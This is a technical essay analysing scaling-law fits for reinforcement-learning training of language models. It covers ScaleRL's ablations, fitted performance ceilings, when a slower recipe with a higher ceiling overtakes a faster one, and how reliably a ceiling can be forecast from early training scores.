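Khatri and colleagues list seven leave-one-out runs. Each reverses one of ScaleRL's choices, going back to the DAPO loss, lower precision, PPO-off-policy-8, GRPO's averaging, GRPO's normalisation, batches that include uninformative groups, or the length penalty. All the fitted ceilings lie within the 0.02 margin of error. Switching from CISPO to DAPO made little difference to the ceiling, and neither did lowering the precision, which had changed it by nine points in the first round.

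One explanation is that several components repair the same fault. Suppose that a token's true ratio is 1.24 and a rounding error turns it into 1.27. Under DAPO with a limit of 1.26, the token drops out of the update. Under CISPO, its weight changes from 1.24 to 1.27. Better precision would therefore help DAPO a lot and CISPO very little. This mechanism is a guess, but it fits the observation by Khatri and colleagues that the precision fix brings large gains with GRPO and DAPO-style losses. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats loss functions and precision as remedies for the same problem. The corrections it compares for the mismatch include several ways of limiting token ratios, GSPO's whole-solution ratio and a change of number format.

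The first-round ceilings may also have been wrong, because they came from short runs, many of them unstable, and a run that is starting to break down can look much like one that is levelling off. The plain recipe's ceiling at infinite compute is partly hypothetical, since the recipe broke down long before anyone could see where its performance would settle. A close fit is only weak evidence that a fitted ceiling is right. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, one S-curve with a fitted ceiling of 100% accounts for 98.2% of the variation in scores on the MATH500 benchmark, while a straight line with no ceiling accounts for 97.5%.

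Both explanations probably contribute, and under either one a ceiling belongs to a whole recipe. ScaleRL levels off near 0.61 for this model and these problems, but the nine-point increase in the ceiling from 32-bit precision applies only to the recipe in which Khatri and colleagues first tested it. A developer who wants to know what a component will do has to test it in the recipe they plan to run.

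Leave-one-out tests can also miss the effects of components that compensate for each other. If CISPO and better precision each make up for the loss of the other, removing either one does no harm, and a developer might conclude that neither matters, even though removing both could bring back most of the original problem. Testing all 21 pairs of the seven reversions would take 336,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the roughly 400,000 that Khatri and colleagues used for their entire study.

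They keep the apparently redundant components for a related reason. Removing the precision fix from ScaleRL hurt performance on the larger Scout model, although it had made little difference on the smaller model. DAPO can match CISPO's ceiling within ScaleRL, but only with careful tuning of the clipping threshold. A component with no measurable benefit in one set-up can therefore still help in another.

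The leave-one-out variants did differ in speed. If the midpoints were equal, DAPO's exponent of 1.77 against CISPO's 2.01 would mean that the DAPO version needs about 16% more compute to make 90% of its gain. That saving is worth having on a large run, but the evidence for it is thin, since it comes from one run of each. The exponent moved further, from 1.92 to 2.44, when Khatri and colleagues wrote 8 solutions per problem instead of 16, a change they treated as unimportant. (Those two fits had different ceilings, which accounts for some of the change.)

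### Conflicting claims

Khatri and colleagues also classify the components in their abstract and conference slides, but those classifications don't always match the experiments. In the table, "same ceiling" means the ceilings differ by no more than 0.02.

| Choice | First round | Leave-one-out runs | Abstract or slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss function | Much higher ceiling | Same ceiling, different speed | Ceiling |
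| 32-bit output layer | Ceiling up from 0.52 to 0.61 | Same ceiling | Ceiling |
| PipelineRL | Faster, similar ceiling | Same ceiling | Speed |
| Loss averaging | Higher ceiling | Same ceiling | Speed |
| Advantage normalisation | Little difference | Same ceiling | Speed |
| Dropping uninformative groups | Higher ceiling | Same ceiling | Not classified |
| Retiring easy problems | Higher ceiling | No run listed | Speed |

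The paper's claims conflict most clearly on the data curriculum, which retires easy problems. Khatri and colleagues write in the abstract that it mainly changes efficiency, and the ICLR 2026 version keeps this claim. But their first-round plot shows a higher ceiling, and they describe it that way in the text. A similar conflict over loss averaging is easy to resolve because the leave-one-out result matches the abstract. The curriculum isn't in their list of leave-one-out runs, so the direct evidence favours a higher ceiling, at least in the plain recipe. It may well affect only speed within ScaleRL, as most of the other components do, but that is an extrapolation.

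Khatri and colleagues make two different claims about PipelineRL. In the main text, they say that it reaches a similar ceiling faster because chips spend less time idle. In an appendix, they say that it is one of the very few choices that also change the ceiling. They explain that PipelineRL trains on fresher solutions, which keeps the model that writes the solutions closer to the model being trained. Either effect is possible, though less idle time could hardly raise a ceiling by itself. But in the caption to their comparison, they call PipelineRL only "slightly better" at large compute, and the leave-one-out run with PPO-off-policy-8 ended within the margin of error. On this evidence, PipelineRL mostly improves speed.

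The slides by Khatri and colleagues list the CISPO loss and 32-bit precision under "Higher asymptote", and PipelineRL and the curriculum under training efficiency. The placement of CISPO and 32-bit precision follows the first round, but the leave-one-out results would put CISPO under efficiency too. Anyone using the slides as a general guide to which components raise ceilings would be relying on results from the plain recipe for some components and from ScaleRL for others.

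### Results from other teams

Other teams have tried some of the same components on different models and tasks. *LongR* (2026) trains models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to reason over long documents, and changes the loss function while keeping the rest of its recipe fixed. On the larger model, CISPO improved the overall LongBench v2 score by 8.35 points over the fine-tuned starting model, and GSPO by 8.75. *LongR* describes both as comparable to DAPO, and keeps DAPO as its default because it gave the strongest and most balanced results overall. These results don't fit well with a general rule that DAPO has a low ceiling, but they agree well with the leave-one-out runs, where the loss also made little difference in a recipe that already worked. However, *LongR* compares benchmark scores, so a difference in ceilings could still appear with more training.

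*CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) tested much of the ScaleRL recipe, including CISPO, the precision fix, batch-level normalisation and both kinds of problem filtering, on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Across five sets of test problems, this partial recipe beat the paper's version of GRPO on two and lost on three. For example, it scored 19.1% against 16.7% on selected MATH-500 problems, but 5.4% against 8.4% on a general reasoning test.

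ScaleRL was a baseline for a competing method, so Chen and colleagues had no particular reason to maximize its performance. The model was also very weak. They point out that a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time may need 10,000 or more attempts at it for a stable update, and no choice of averaging or clipping can make up for too few attempts. Their result is therefore poor evidence against ScaleRL's ceiling on an 8-billion-parameter model, but it suggests that the recipe's advantage depends on the model, much as the effect of each component depends on the recipe.

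*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, the theorem-proving work that uses the same S-curve, compares the fitted ceilings of different algorithms. It sensibly treats them as an additional measure and still trains the algorithms for a long time, because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

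## Check whether an early leader will be overtaken

A recipe that leads after 4,000 GPU-hours can still lose to a slower one with a higher ceiling if the final run is long enough for the two curves to cross. Khatri and colleagues report this happening between published recipes, between batch sizes and between limits on answer length. They checked some of these cases by training past the fitted range, while others rely on extrapolating a fitted curve.

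### Five published recipes

Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with their own versions of four other recipes, including the one used for Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral. They ran every recipe on the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same maths problems.

| Recipe | Loss | Generation scheme |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GRPO, clipping at 0.2 on both sides | PPO-off-policy-8 |
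| DAPO | DAPO, upper limit 0.26 | PPO-off-policy-8 |
| Magistral | Similar to DAPO | PipelineRL |
| MiniMax | CISPO, with a 32-bit output layer | PPO-off-policy |
| ScaleRL | CISPO, with a 32-bit output layer | PipelineRL |

These are reimplementations with some changes, so the results don't rank the companies' released models. The biggest change was to how DAPO redraws problems to replace uninformative ones. In this codebase each generating chip had a fixed share of the problems, so if one chip had to redraw many, the others would have been idle until it finished. Khatri and colleagues instead started with 1,280 answers per batch and dropped the uninformative groups, which still left more than ScaleRL's 768. They argue that this favours DAPO if anything. They also used the clipping limit that worked best in their own tests instead of the DAPO team's 0.28. The comparison therefore looks reasonably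 fair to DAPO, although the version tested is not exactly the published method.

ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling, at 0.61. Khatri and colleagues claim only that methods that look better on small budgets can be worse "when extrapolated to large-compute regimes". They then trained each recipe for longer, and the later scores closely followed the predicted curves for stable recipes, of which they name ScaleRL and MiniMax. They don't claim the same match for DAPO or Magistral. The DeepSeek version became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, so any later crossing with it is only an extrapolation. The evidence for ScaleRL's advantage over MiniMax is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of its advantage over the other three.

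### Larger batches and longer answers

For batch size and answer length, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the planned budget, extrapolated it to the end, and kept training to see whether the forecast held. The fitted values are:

| Run | Ceiling | Exponent | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 answers per batch | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 768 answers per batch (standard) | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
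| 2,048 answers per batch | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Standard batch, answers up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |

Khatri and colleagues describe a general pattern in which larger batches learn more slowly but reach a higher ceiling. In the table, only the batch of 2,048 shows this pattern. The ceilings for 512 and 768 differ by only 0.005, and with a shared starting score of 0.30, the batch of 768 is ahead from 1,500 GPU-hours onward. It learns slightly faster and has a slightly higher ceiling, so there is no overtaking to predict.

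The strongest evidence of overtaking comes from the 100,000 GPU-hour run, which used 2,048 answers per batch. Its measured scores levelled off near 0.65, about four points above the standard run's fitted ceiling, so the standard run would have to rise well past that ceiling to stay ahead.

The larger batch was slower in large part because each update took more GPU-hours. It made half of its gain in roughly 800 updates at about 13.5 GPU-hours each, while the standard run needed around 1,700 updates at about 1.5 GPU-hours each. (These figures assume a steady rate throughout.) Each update therefore took nine times as many GPU-hours for a batch 2.7 times as large. Khatri and colleagues once call the batch 2,048 problems, but their other descriptions fit 2,048 answers. A laboratory with different hardware could see the same two recipes cross at a very different number of GPU-hours.

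Whether an early lead is visible can also depend on the score. On outside benchmarks, smaller-batch runs stopped improving early even while their validation scores kept rising. Khatri and colleagues write that the larger batch did much better on these benchmarks at every stage, so a laboratory tracking them might never have seen the smaller batch lead. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are, would not have helped predict the change in lead, because it fell almost identically per update in both runs.

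Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens also raised the fitted ceiling by 3.5 points. When Khatri and colleagues extended the longer-answer run, its scores followed the higher curve the fit had predicted, and they report that it overtook the shorter-answer run on validation problems and outside tests. But according to the fits, the curves cross far beyond 16,000 GPU-hours, the length of the standard ScaleRL runs in their leave-one-out tests. If the shorter-answer run stopped there, the exact crossing point depends on comparing the longer-answer run's measured curve with an extrapolation of the shorter-answer run's curve. The shorter-answer curve is the safer of the two to extrapolate because it is within a point of its ceiling by 16,000 GPU-hours.

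### Find the crossing

The scores below are calculated from the fitted values rather than measured, and they assume a starting score of 0.30 for all three runs.

| GPU-hours | Standard | 32,000 tokens | 2,048 answers per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 34.3% | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 57.9% | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.8% | 52.7% |
| 30,000 | 60.7% | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.6% | 62.1% |
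| 100,000 | 61.0% | 64.0% | 63.7% |

At 8,000 GPU-hours, the long-answer run is 16 points behind the standard run. It overtakes the standard run at about 34,600 GPU-hours, when both are at 60.8%. The larger batch overtakes at about 38,000 GPU-hours. If the starting score were 0 instead of 0.30, the crossings would happen at about 49,500 and 57,000 GPU-hours.

As with the invented recipes P and Q, the gains hint that the leader will be overtaken before it happens. Between 8,000 and 16,000 GPU-hours, the standard run gains 2.2 points and the long-answer run gains 11. But at 4,000 GPU-hours, where many of the first-round comparisons stopped, the long-answer run has made only 12% of its eventual gain.

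To find the crossing in general, let $f$ stand for the faster recipe and $h$ for the one with the higher ceiling. Write $G = A - R_0$ for the total gain of each and $x = (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$. The log-sigmoid law then gives each recipe a score of $R_0 + G/(1+x)$. Setting the two scores equal and multiplying out gives

$$G_h - G_f = G_f\,x_h - G_h\,x_f$$

The left side is the difference between the ceilings, here 0.035. The right side reflects how much further the slower recipe still has to go and shrinks toward zero as compute grows. The slower recipe leads once the right side is smaller than the left.

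If the two exponents are equal, the equation has an exact solution:

$$C^* = \left(\frac{G_f\,M_h^B - G_h\,M_f^B}{G_h - G_f}\right)^{1/B}$$

where $M$ is the midpoint compute of each recipe. With an exponent of 1.9 for both, this puts the crossing between the standard and long-answer runs at about 34,300 GPU-hours, very close to the numerical answer. When the exponents differ a lot, it is better to solve the first equation numerically. That can produce a second crossing at very low compute, which is of no interest if it falls outside the range of the fit. In the long-answer example it lies at far less than a billionth of a GPU-hour.

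With equal exponents, a crossing exists only if

$$\left(\frac{M_h}{M_f}\right)^B > \frac{G_h}{G_f}$$

In the example, one recipe can overtake the other only if the slower recipe's midpoint is at least 6% later than the faster one's, and it is more than four times as late. If the condition fails, the recipe with the higher ceiling leads from the start. Some changes bring both an early lead and a higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues report that the larger Scout model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

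The starting score matters so much because lowering it adds the same amount to both recipes' gains in the formula. The slower recipe's advantage then becomes smaller relative to the total gain, so that recipe takes longer to catch up. Anyone repeating the calculation should measure the starting score, because a plausible guess can move the crossing by 15,000 GPU-hours.

Errors in the fitted ceiling have an even larger effect. Lowering the long-answer ceiling from 0.645 to 0.625, with everything else fixed, moves the crossing from 34,600 to about 54,000 GPU-hours, and raising it to 0.665 moves the crossing to about 27,000. A shift of 0.02 is within the error margin for a single fitted ceiling. A real refit would also change the exponent and midpoint, so these figures show only how sensitive the crossing is to the ceiling.

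### Choose for the planned budget

Khatri and colleagues recommend raising a recipe's performance ceiling before improving how fast training approaches it because, as Wolfe explains, longer training can make up for lost speed. This is a good argument when the compute budget can grow, but a higher ceiling doesn't help if the budget is fixed and the run ends far below it.

If the final run lasts 16,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe finishes 7 points ahead of the long-answer recipe, which needs about 31,000 GPU-hours to reach the same score. Khatri and colleagues made a similar choice, using the shorter reasoning limit in most of their experiments so they could iterate faster.

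A better rule is to compare the recipes' predicted scores at the planned budget. A recipe that is ahead by more than 0.02 should win. This can be the faster recipe, despite its lower ceiling, if the budget ends before the other overtakes it. When the predicted scores are within 0.02 of each other, the fits are too imprecise to choose between them, and it makes sense to decide by stability and cost or to repeat the short runs. The 0.02 margin comes from fitted ceilings, so using it for scores at a given budget is a simplification, but a forecast score is unlikely to be much more accurate than the fitted ceiling it depends on.

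In the long-answer example, the two recipes are within 0.02 of each other from about 26,000 to 56,000 GPU-hours, so a wrong choice in that range would probably lose only a couple of points. Outside that range, choosing the standard recipe at 16,000 GPU-hours is safer than choosing the long-answer recipe at 100,000. At 16,000, the standard recipe wins comfortably even if the long-answer ceiling is 0.665. At 100,000, the long-answer recipe leads by 3 points, but it would lead by only 1 if its ceiling were 0.625.

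If the fitted ceilings are within 0.02 of each other, there is no good reason to expect the slower recipe to overtake the faster one. It then makes sense to refit both curves with a shared ceiling and choose the faster recipe. This applies to the batches of 512 and 768 answers.

Even the 0.035 advantage of long answers is only about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, which is roughly 0.025. The extended training and the outside tests make the advantage more believable.

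### The best number of answers per problem changes with the budget

So far, each recipe has kept the same settings as its budget grew. But the best settings can depend on the budget, so the winner of a short comparison may be badly tuned for a long run.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this for the number of answers per problem. They measured the budget as the total number of answers generated:

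$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

Here $B_p$ is the number of problems per batch, $n$ the number of answers per problem and $M$ the number of updates. For a fixed budget, raising $n$ means fewer updates or fewer problems per batch. With 32 problems per batch and a budget of a million answers, 8 answers per problem allow about 3,900 updates, while 512 allow only 61. With a budget of 64 million answers, 512 answers per problem also allow about 3,900 updates.

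Cheng and colleagues varied $n$ from 8 to 2,048 and $B_p$ from 32 to 1,024 in powers of two, within limits on the total batch size. All their experiments, on three models, took about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two sets of maths problems. The model initially solved the easy problems 30–60% of the time and the hard ones at most 6.25% of the time. Because a larger batch can support larger updates, they increased the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Without this adjustment, the runs with many answers per problem could have looked worse than they were.

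For each value of $n$, the number of answers per problem, they fitted an S-shaped curve of validation score against compute. They then found which $n$ had the highest curve at each compute budget. Scores improved quickly and levelled off early with small $n$, but kept improving for longer with larger $n$, so the best $n$ rose with the budget. With 32 problems per batch on the easy set, the best $n$ levelled off at 512, and raising $n$ to 2,048 brought no further improvement. On the hard set, the best $n$ levelled off at a lower value, and 512 gave worse final scores.

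With a limited budget, sampling fewer answers per problem works better on harder problems because it allows more frequent updates on the ones that the model sometimes solves. A model that rarely succeeds does need more attempts to find a correct solution, but Cheng and colleagues explain that many of the extra attempts go to problems that it still never solves, and it learns nothing from those.

The best $n$ also depends on the target score. It was larger for getting all four of four sampled answers right than for getting at least one right on easy problems, but smaller on hard problems. A laboratory that cares about reliability could therefore choose a different $n$ from one that wants the model to solve new problems occasionally, even with the same model and budget.

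Part of the benefit of a large $n$ might come from a more accurate group average in GRPO. Cheng and colleagues tested this by generating 256 answers per problem, using all of them for the average, and training on a random 64. This did about as well as generating only 64, and training on all 256 did better. They conclude that the gain comes mainly from exploring a wider range of solutions. They also argue that a larger $n$ spreads progress more evenly when training on some problems interferes with others.

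The levelling-off point changes with the training setup, so a value from one recipe may not suit another. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, it fell from 512 to 256, and larger values led to overfitting. For Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B, using more than 8 answers also helped at high budgets, but on easy problems their validation scores stopped improving or got worse at 128. In smaller tests with PPO and CISPO, the best $n$ also generally rose with compute, so the pattern doesn't seem specific to GRPO.

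The number of problems per batch, $B_p$, mattered less than $n$. On the easy set, changing $n$ moved the validation score by 9.2%, while changing $B_p$ moved it by 1.9%. On the hard set, the effects were 3.1% for $n$ (3.8% on Cheng and colleagues' project page) and 2.2% for $B_p$. Each validation score averages four answers to each of 300 problems and has a sampling error of up to 1.4 points, so the smaller effects are hard to distinguish from noise. It is much clearer that the best $n$ grows on easy problems.

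Khatri and colleagues seem to disagree, finding that the number of answers per problem hardly mattered. But they tried only 8 to 32 answers, with the total batch fixed at 768, and they say clearer differences may appear with batches of 2,000 or more. Cheng and colleagues covered a far wider range. With a fixed batch of 8,192 answers on easy problems, they found that short runs should use more problems with fewer answers each, and long runs should use fewer problems with more answers each. On hard problems, the best split rose and fell with the number of updates, following no simple rule.

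For a new model, Cheng and colleagues advise first setting $n$ according to the planned budget, then choosing the smallest number of problems per batch that keeps training stable, and using the rest of the budget for updates. A larger $n$ will often still be behind when a short run ends, so a laboratory that picks whichever $n$ scores best in a short run will tend to pick one that is too small for the full run. Laboratories should therefore include at least one larger value of $n$ in the short runs of both recipes and compare the fitted curves at the final budget.

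## Judge how early the ceiling can be known

An error of 0.02 in a fitted ceiling can move the point where one recipe overtakes another by almost 20,000 GPU-hours, so it matters how early in a run the ceiling can be trusted. The *extrapolation factor* is one measure of how hard Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts. It is the compute at which a forecast is checked divided by the largest compute used in the fit.

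### How much was left to forecast

The extrapolation factors were between 2 and 3. The shares in the table come from the published curve parameters. The last column shows how far the score had to rise between the end of the fit and the check, first for a starting score of 0.30 and then for 0.

| Run | Fit ends (GPU-hours) | Check (GPU-hours) | Factor | Gain made by end of fit | Gain made by check | Rise to forecast (points) |
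|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, 2,048 answers per batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 93% | 98% | 1.6 to 3.1 |
| Scout, the larger model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 2.8 | 90% | 98% | 3.3 to 5.7 |
| 8B model, standard ScaleRL | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2.0 | 90% | 97% | 2.2 to 4.3 |

For the largest run, with a ceiling of 0.645, an exponent of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours, the calculation is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (10{,}909/50{,}000)^{1.70}} \approx 0.930, \qquad \frac{1}{1 + (10{,}909/100{,}000)^{1.70}} \approx 0.977$$

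The second half of the run therefore produced 4.7% of the total gain. A prediction of no further improvement after 50,000 GPU-hours would have been wrong by 0.016 in pass rate if the run started at 0.30, or by 0.03 if it started at zero. For comparison, the error margin for a fitted ceiling is 0.02.

The test also provides little evidence about whether the curve bends. At 50,000 GPU-hours the fitted S-curve is rising by 2.6 points per doubling. A curve that kept rising at that rate, with no ceiling, would be only one point above the S-curve at 100,000. The second half of the run contains about 37 evaluations, so a steady one-point gap would probably be visible, but the fitted ceilings of identical runs can differ by about that much. A run to 200,000 GPU-hours would be a much more convincing test, because the gap would be three points.

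Adding the second half of the data raises the fitted ceiling by 0.01, which is negligible for predicting the score. But it raises the estimated gain still available after 100,000 GPU-hours from 0.8 points to roughly 1.8, which would matter to a laboratory deciding whether to keep training.

The 100,000 GPU-hour run shows that ScaleRL stayed stable and that its score didn't drift away from the curve late in training, but it doesn't show that anyone could have known the ceiling after 4,000 GPU-hours. A forecast from that point to 100,000 would have an extrapolation factor of 25.

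Scout is the best test of the three, because its forecast extrapolates by a larger factor and its score had further to rise. The run with answers of up to 32,000 tokens may have been a harder test still. It overtook the standard run, and on the fitted curves that happens at about 35,000 GPU-hours. If it lasted 36,000, the fit used the first 18,000, by which point the score had made 71% of its gain, and the forecast covered between six and seven points. That would be good evidence for the method, but only for forecasting to twice the compute used in the fit.

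### Why early scores can't fix the ceiling

The formula itself shows what goes wrong with shorter runs. When $C$ is far below the midpoint, $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$ is much larger than 1, and the log-sigmoid law reduces to

$$R(C) \approx R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^B}\,C^B$$

The ceiling and the midpoint now appear only in the fraction in front of $C^B$. Doubling the total gain and multiplying the midpoint by $2^{1/B}$ leaves this fraction unchanged, so we can't use the early scores to tell the two cases apart. Statisticians call parameters like these *unidentifiable*.

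The large-batch run, for example, has a total gain of 0.345 if we assume a starting score of 0.30. Doubling that gain raises the ceiling to 0.99. If the midpoint also moves from 10,909 to about 16,400 GPU-hours, the altered curve gives a pass rate of 35.7% at 4,000 GPU-hours, compared with 35.3% for the original. That difference is no larger than the sampling error of one evaluation. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the original curve gives 64% and the altered one 96%.

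Around the midpoint, where the curve is almost straight against the logarithm of compute, there is a different problem:

$$R(C) \approx \frac{A + R_0}{2} + \frac{(A - R_0)B}{4}\,\ln\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}$$

A straight stretch of the S-curve determines only two numbers, a height and a slope. The ceiling, exponent and midpoint all have to be fitted even when the starting score is known, so many combinations of them match the same line. To tell them apart, the run has to continue until the curve bends below the line by more than the noise. For the standard ScaleRL run, the gap is 1.3 points at twice the midpoint and 7.2 points at four times the midpoint. Twice the midpoint is about 5,100 GPU-hours, so a 4,000 GPU-hour run of this recipe ends before the bend is clear.

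### Use a line instead

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, from July 2026, concludes that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling without runs long enough to reach saturation, and fits the log-linear law instead:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B_{\text{lin}}\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

$C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute that the experimenter chooses, $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the fitted score at that amount, and $B_{\text{lin}}$ is the fitted gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Ordinary linear regression fits $R_{\text{ref}}$ and $B_{\text{lin}}$ without a search over ceilings.

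The experiments used chess, which made it practical to vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together. The team pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, written as sequences of moves. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution. The sweep covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, at four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Only the 20-million-parameter runs went far enough to determine an S-curve.

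The lines could be predicted from pretraining. Models with a lower pretraining loss had a higher fitted score at the reference compute, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99, and models that had seen more pretraining data had steeper lines. When the team left out one run and predicted it from the others, the forecast was good as long as they used the run's actual pretraining loss. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths showed the same pattern across checkpoints pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

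Unlike the forecast in Khatri and colleagues, this one predicts a new run from similar runs and doesn't need the first half of the new run, so it could be more useful to a laboratory that hasn't started training. But leaving out one run at a time only tests the law within the range the experiments covered. The paper also extends its law to models with 2 billion parameters and to ten times the largest reference compute, where it has no runs to check the predictions against.

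The line has no ceiling. If the standard ScaleRL run kept its midpoint slope, it would pass 100% at about 99,000 GPU-hours. The chess results show the first signs of this problem, with fitted slopes that were too small on the easiest puzzles, where strong models were already close to their limit. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* therefore treats its law as a local trend and fits it on puzzles of intermediate difficulty that the models had not yet mastered.

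Other teams have reported straight lines too. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Meta's April 2026 post introducing its flagship model, Muse Spark, reports training scores that rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates. This is weak evidence against a ceiling, because any S-curve looks straight near its midpoint and training scores can keep rising through memorization.

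*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also lists *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, published at the language-processing conference ACL in 2026, among the works that use a log-linear law, although the main result of *Scaling Behaviors* is a power law in model size, data and compute. This is less of a conflict than it seems, because a slow power law and a log-linear law are the same for practical purposes over a few doublings of compute. If an error measure falls by 3% with each doubling, it stands at 94.1% of its original value after two doublings, and a straight line with the same initial slope gives 94%. *Scaling Behaviors* tested its forecasts only on held-out problems from the training source.

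### One run bends and another doesn't

In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested the line against the S-curve. The team trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base in two separate runs, one on 48,000 maths problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Each update used 512 problems with 16 answers each. The team fitted both laws to the scores up to update 200, continued training to update 350 and compared the new scores with the forecasts. Compute nearly doubled between those two updates, so the extrapolation factor was about the same as for the 100,000 GPU-hour run.

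The maths run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, so the line overshot its later scores by a growing margin, and the S-curve predicted them better on average and on most benchmarks. Which law fits better can therefore depend on slight differences in training data, even for the same model.

The fits up to update 200 gave no reliable warning of this. On ACPBench, a planning benchmark, the line explained 93.4% of the variation in the mixed run's scores and the S-curve 92.6%. The S-curve then made the better forecast. In the maths run it was the other way round: the S-curve had the closer fit on four of the five benchmarks, yet the run as a whole went on to follow the line. A laboratory that chose the law with the better fit would have chosen badly in both cases. (The line can fit better despite having fewer fitted numbers because its height is free, while the S-curve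 has to start from the base model's measured score.)

The fitted ceilings were also unstable. In the maths run, the fit gave the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench a ceiling of 100%, the same as MATH500, and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. That ceiling is the highest value the search allowed, not a property of the recipe.

Another check involves the unit of compute. The team fitted every curve twice, once against GPU-hours and once against the number of updates. Suppose that GPU-hours grow as a power of the number of updates, $C = k s^a$, where $s$ is the number of updates. Then

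$$\left(\frac{C_{\text{mid}}}{C}\right)^B = \left(\frac{s_{\text{mid}}}{s}\right)^{aB}$$

so changing the unit should change the exponent and leave the ceiling exactly as it was. The relationship in these runs was close to such a power. Yet the mixed run's ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 48.5% with GPU-hours and 38.0% with updates. At update 200 the model scored 36.7%. By one fit, then, the run had made less than half of its gain, and by the other it had almost finished. Some of the other ceilings barely moved. On AIME 2025, the mixed run's were 35.8% and 36.2%. Fitting a run in both units takes a few seconds and needs no extra training, so there is little reason to skip it.

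### Why both laws fit the same run

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* explains the close fits with a simplified model of training. To solve a problem, the language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. After some training it carries out valid strategies as well as it ever will, and from then on the only thing that changes is how often it picks one. Call this probability $u$. For a single training problem and very small updates, and ignoring a small penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, it changes according to

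$$\frac{du}{dC} = k\,[u(1-u)]^2$$

where $C$ is the training time since that point and $k$ is a constant. Progress is slow when $u$ is near 0, because the model rarely picks a valid strategy that training could reinforce. It is slow again near 1, because few mistakes remain. Starting from a probability $p$, the exact solution is

$$kC = H(u) - H(p), \qquad H(u) = \frac{2u-1}{u(1-u)} + 2\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

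This is neither a log-sigmoid nor a log-linear curve. The paper proves that, over any stretch of training in which $u$ rises from $a$ to $b$, some log-sigmoid curve stays within a small distance of the true score, and so does some straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both possible errors shrink with the square of $b - a$, so halving $b - a$ cuts them to about a quarter. The results extend from the training problem to other problems that benefit from the same strategies.

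The paper gives inconsistent bounds on the errors. Its main text puts them below 1% for stretches up to 30 points wide. But in an appendix example where $u$ rises from 65% to 95%, the bounds are 4.9 points for the S-curve and 1.75 points for the line. These are worst-case limits, so the actual errors could be much smaller. In most of the cases the appendix plots, the S-curve has the tighter bound.

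The theorems guarantee a good fit only within the stretch, not beyond it. According to the proof, the fitted ceiling also need not equal the score that training eventually approaches. A very close fit is therefore to be expected whether the ceiling is right or wrong.

The exact solution can show how wrong an early estimate of the ceiling might be. Suppose valid strategies always succeed and others never do, so the true ceiling is 100%, and suppose $u$ starts at 10%. We can then fit a log-sigmoid curve that has the same starting score as the exact curve and matches its height, slope and curvature at a chosen point.

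| Pass rate at the matching point | Ceiling of the matching S-curve |
|---|---|
| 40% | over 600% |
| 50% | 127% |
| 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 94% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 95% | 99% |

There is no noise in this example, so more evaluations wouldn't help. Up to the halfway point, the matching ceiling is impossible. It then passes through the right value, falls too low, and slowly rises again as the run approaches the true ceiling. Late in training, the exact curve levels off more slowly than a log-sigmoid does, so the S-curve that matches this slow final rise has too low a ceiling. In the 100,000 GPU-hour run, the estimated ceiling rose slightly and the exponent fell, which would fit this pattern. However, both changes are small enough to be chance, and a model with one training problem is much simpler than a real run.

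### The case for trusting the fits

The best reply from Khatri and colleagues is that their stable recipes did match their predicted curves. They report this for the leave-one-out runs, the three independent ScaleRL runs, the larger batch, the longer answers, Scout, and a run trained on both maths and code. If fitted ceilings were mostly accidents of the fitting range, some of these runs should have drifted well away from their forecasts. The repeated runs also produced similar ceilings, which wouldn't happen if the data barely constrained the ceiling.

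This is a good reply for forecasts made after about 90% of the gain has occurred. Their validation scores are also much steadier than scores on a contest like AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so their fits use better data than fits to public benchmarks. The mixed maths and code run in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* is independent evidence that plateaus happen and that one can be predicted with an S-curve.

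There are two reasons for caution. First, the claim covers only stable recipes, and a recipe is called stable partly because it keeps following its curve, so the successes are to some extent selected. Second, almost all the published tests extrapolate to twice the compute used for the fit. Nobody has shown that the same fits would work at a factor of 10 or 25, which is often needed to choose a recipe from a short run.

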